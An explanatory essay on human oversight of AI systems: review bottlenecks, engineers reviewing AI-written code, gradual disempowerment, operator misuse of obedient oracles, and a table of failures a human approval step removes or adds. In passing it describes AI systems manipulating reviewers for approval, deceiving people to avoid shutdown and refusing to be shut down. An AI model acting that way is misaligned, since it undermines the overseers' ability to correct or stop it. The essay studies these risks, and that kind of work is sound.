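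Adding reviewers doesn't fully remove the delay from human review. Twenty officials can review twenty plans at once, but each plan still has to wait for its own review. Approving work in larger batches helps more. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a daily check would be little burden even if the system did a vast number of tasks between checks, while work could become very slow if a person had to understand every decision about how the system used its resources.

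The relative delay from human review also depends on how slow the other steps are. If 60 of the 100 days go on a vaccine trial that nobody can speed up, the faster process takes 65.35 days, and dropping the review saves less than 8% of that, so there is little reason to skip it. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, human involvement is almost the only source of delay. If people account for half the delay in a firm's trades, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed.

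### From doing the work to reviewing it

As AI has sped up work at Anthropic, engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which reports on a securities filing. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level.

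If an engineer in 2024 could carefully read a colleague's daily output in half an hour, reading 45 times as much would take more than 22 hours. Engineers can't read all of it that carefully, so they must rely more on tests, samples or other AI systems. Much of the extra code may be routine, and the amount of code is a poor measure of how many important decisions it contains. But the engineers' power to reject code is less useful if they haven't read it.

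In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, but the estimate doesn't show how closely. A researcher who approves each experiment and one who reads a weekly summary could both count as supervisors. The estimate also relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so people depended on AI to measure how much of the work they still led.

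### Losing influence without deciding to

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a view she encountered in San Francisco that people should give up control and entrust their future to a benevolent superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, for instance, would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

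People could also reach a similar result without choosing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, these institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if no AI system is hostile. Loss of human influence in one area can then spread to others. A company that relies on AI and employs few people can lobby for laws that suit it, and those laws can make it easier to do without staff elsewhere.

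The ministry could lose control in the same way. Suppose officials begin by reviewing every answer, then each year stop reviewing a fifth of the categories they still cover, because the answers there have been reliable. Each cut looks reasonable and follows Karnofsky's advice about proven kinds of request. After ten years, officials review only about 11% of the original categories, though no one ever decided to end oversight. The specialists who could have reviewed the rest have probably left, and the ministry has spent their salaries on something else.

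Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that it is hard to reconcile with AI that does what people want. Such a system could warn officials that they were losing control and help them plan how to keep it. People can also keep influence without working, as pensioners do through their savings and votes. On this view, the real dangers are AI with its own aims and a small group seizing power, and gradual disempowerment adds little to them.

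These replies weaken the argument but don't defeat it. The ministry may understand a warning and still cut its reviews because a rival has cut its own. Pensioners rely on laws and institutions that working people help to maintain, so their position may not show what would happen if almost nobody worked. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, since a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. Some such governments give citizens little say, but Norway has remained a strong democracy. A government's dependence on people's work therefore doesn't alone determine how much say they have, and institutions built beforehand may matter a lot.

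### An obedient oracle and its operator

Keeping people in control assumes that they can be trusted with it. An oracle that answers honestly and has no goals of its own gives its power to whoever asks the questions. Bostrom warned that this power might be enough to give the operator a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that the operator might not use it for the common good. He also thought that a great deal could depend on the rules for who asks which questions, in what order, and who hears the answers.

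Aguirre describes how an obedient AI would make it easier to carry out plans that people might refuse to help with. A rich person who wants a chemical weapon can already try to hire chemists, but it is hard to find good ones who will agree to do something so plainly wrong. A capable and loyal AI would remove that obstacle. A dictator whose officials might refuse to carry out a plan, or leak it, would need fewer of them if an oracle did their work.

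Designers could build an oracle that refuses dangerous questions. But *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that making an oracle help defenders more than attackers already requires some success in giving AI the right values, and people had hoped oracles would let them avoid most of that problem. The paper adds that any real system has limited resources, so its designers must in some way choose which users it serves.

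The ministry could also require more than one person to approve each question. Suppose 20 officials have access to the system and each independently has a 1% chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one attempt is about 18%. If each question needs two signatures, misuse requires at least two such officials, the chance of which is about 1.7%. This protection disappears if the minister can order both officials to sign.

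One reader of *Superintelligence 15* took the worry about dictators as an argument for giving a system some autonomy, including the ability to refuse a genocidal command. But the same autonomy could let a sovereign with bad goals refuse to be shut down.

### Failures that a human step removes, leaves or adds

The comparison below assumes that a competent person must approve each important action an advisory system proposes, and that an autonomous system would carry out the same action immediately.

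| Failure | Effect of the human step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals | Removes some of the harm | The reviewer can refuse a plan that is visibly bad, but may approve one whose harm is hidden |
| Manipulation | Adds a reason for it | The system needs the reviewer's approval, so it can gain by influencing the reviewer |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | Leaves them, and may add some | People react to forecasts, which can make the forecasts come true |
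| Reviewer error | Adds it | The reviewer can block good answers, and others may relax because someone has checked |
| Misuse by the operator | Mostly leaves it | A dishonest operator will approve harmful plans, unless someone else must also agree |
| Delay | Adds it | Every action waits for approval, including urgent ones |
| Fast-spreading mistakes | Removes many | The reviewer may catch a mistake before the system repeats it thousands of times |

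Manipulation is the hardest of these to compare. An autonomous system doesn't need approval for each action, but it might still deceive people to stop them from shutting it down. An advisory system has to deal with people constantly, and each answer gives it a chance to influence them. Better training could reduce the motive to manipulate people in both designs.

The benefit of human approval is clearest for mistakes that spread quickly. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A person approving each trade could have stopped the losses early, but a firm that worked that way could not have competed in high-frequency trading.

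Human approval offers much less protection when many people rely on the same bad advice. Another reader of *Superintelligence 15* compared the hundreds of millions of dollars lost by automated trading systems with the hundreds of billions that bankers may have lost in the global financial crisis by relying on unsuitable risk models. If ten health ministries consult the same oracle, officials in all of them could approve the same harmful vaccine in the same week.
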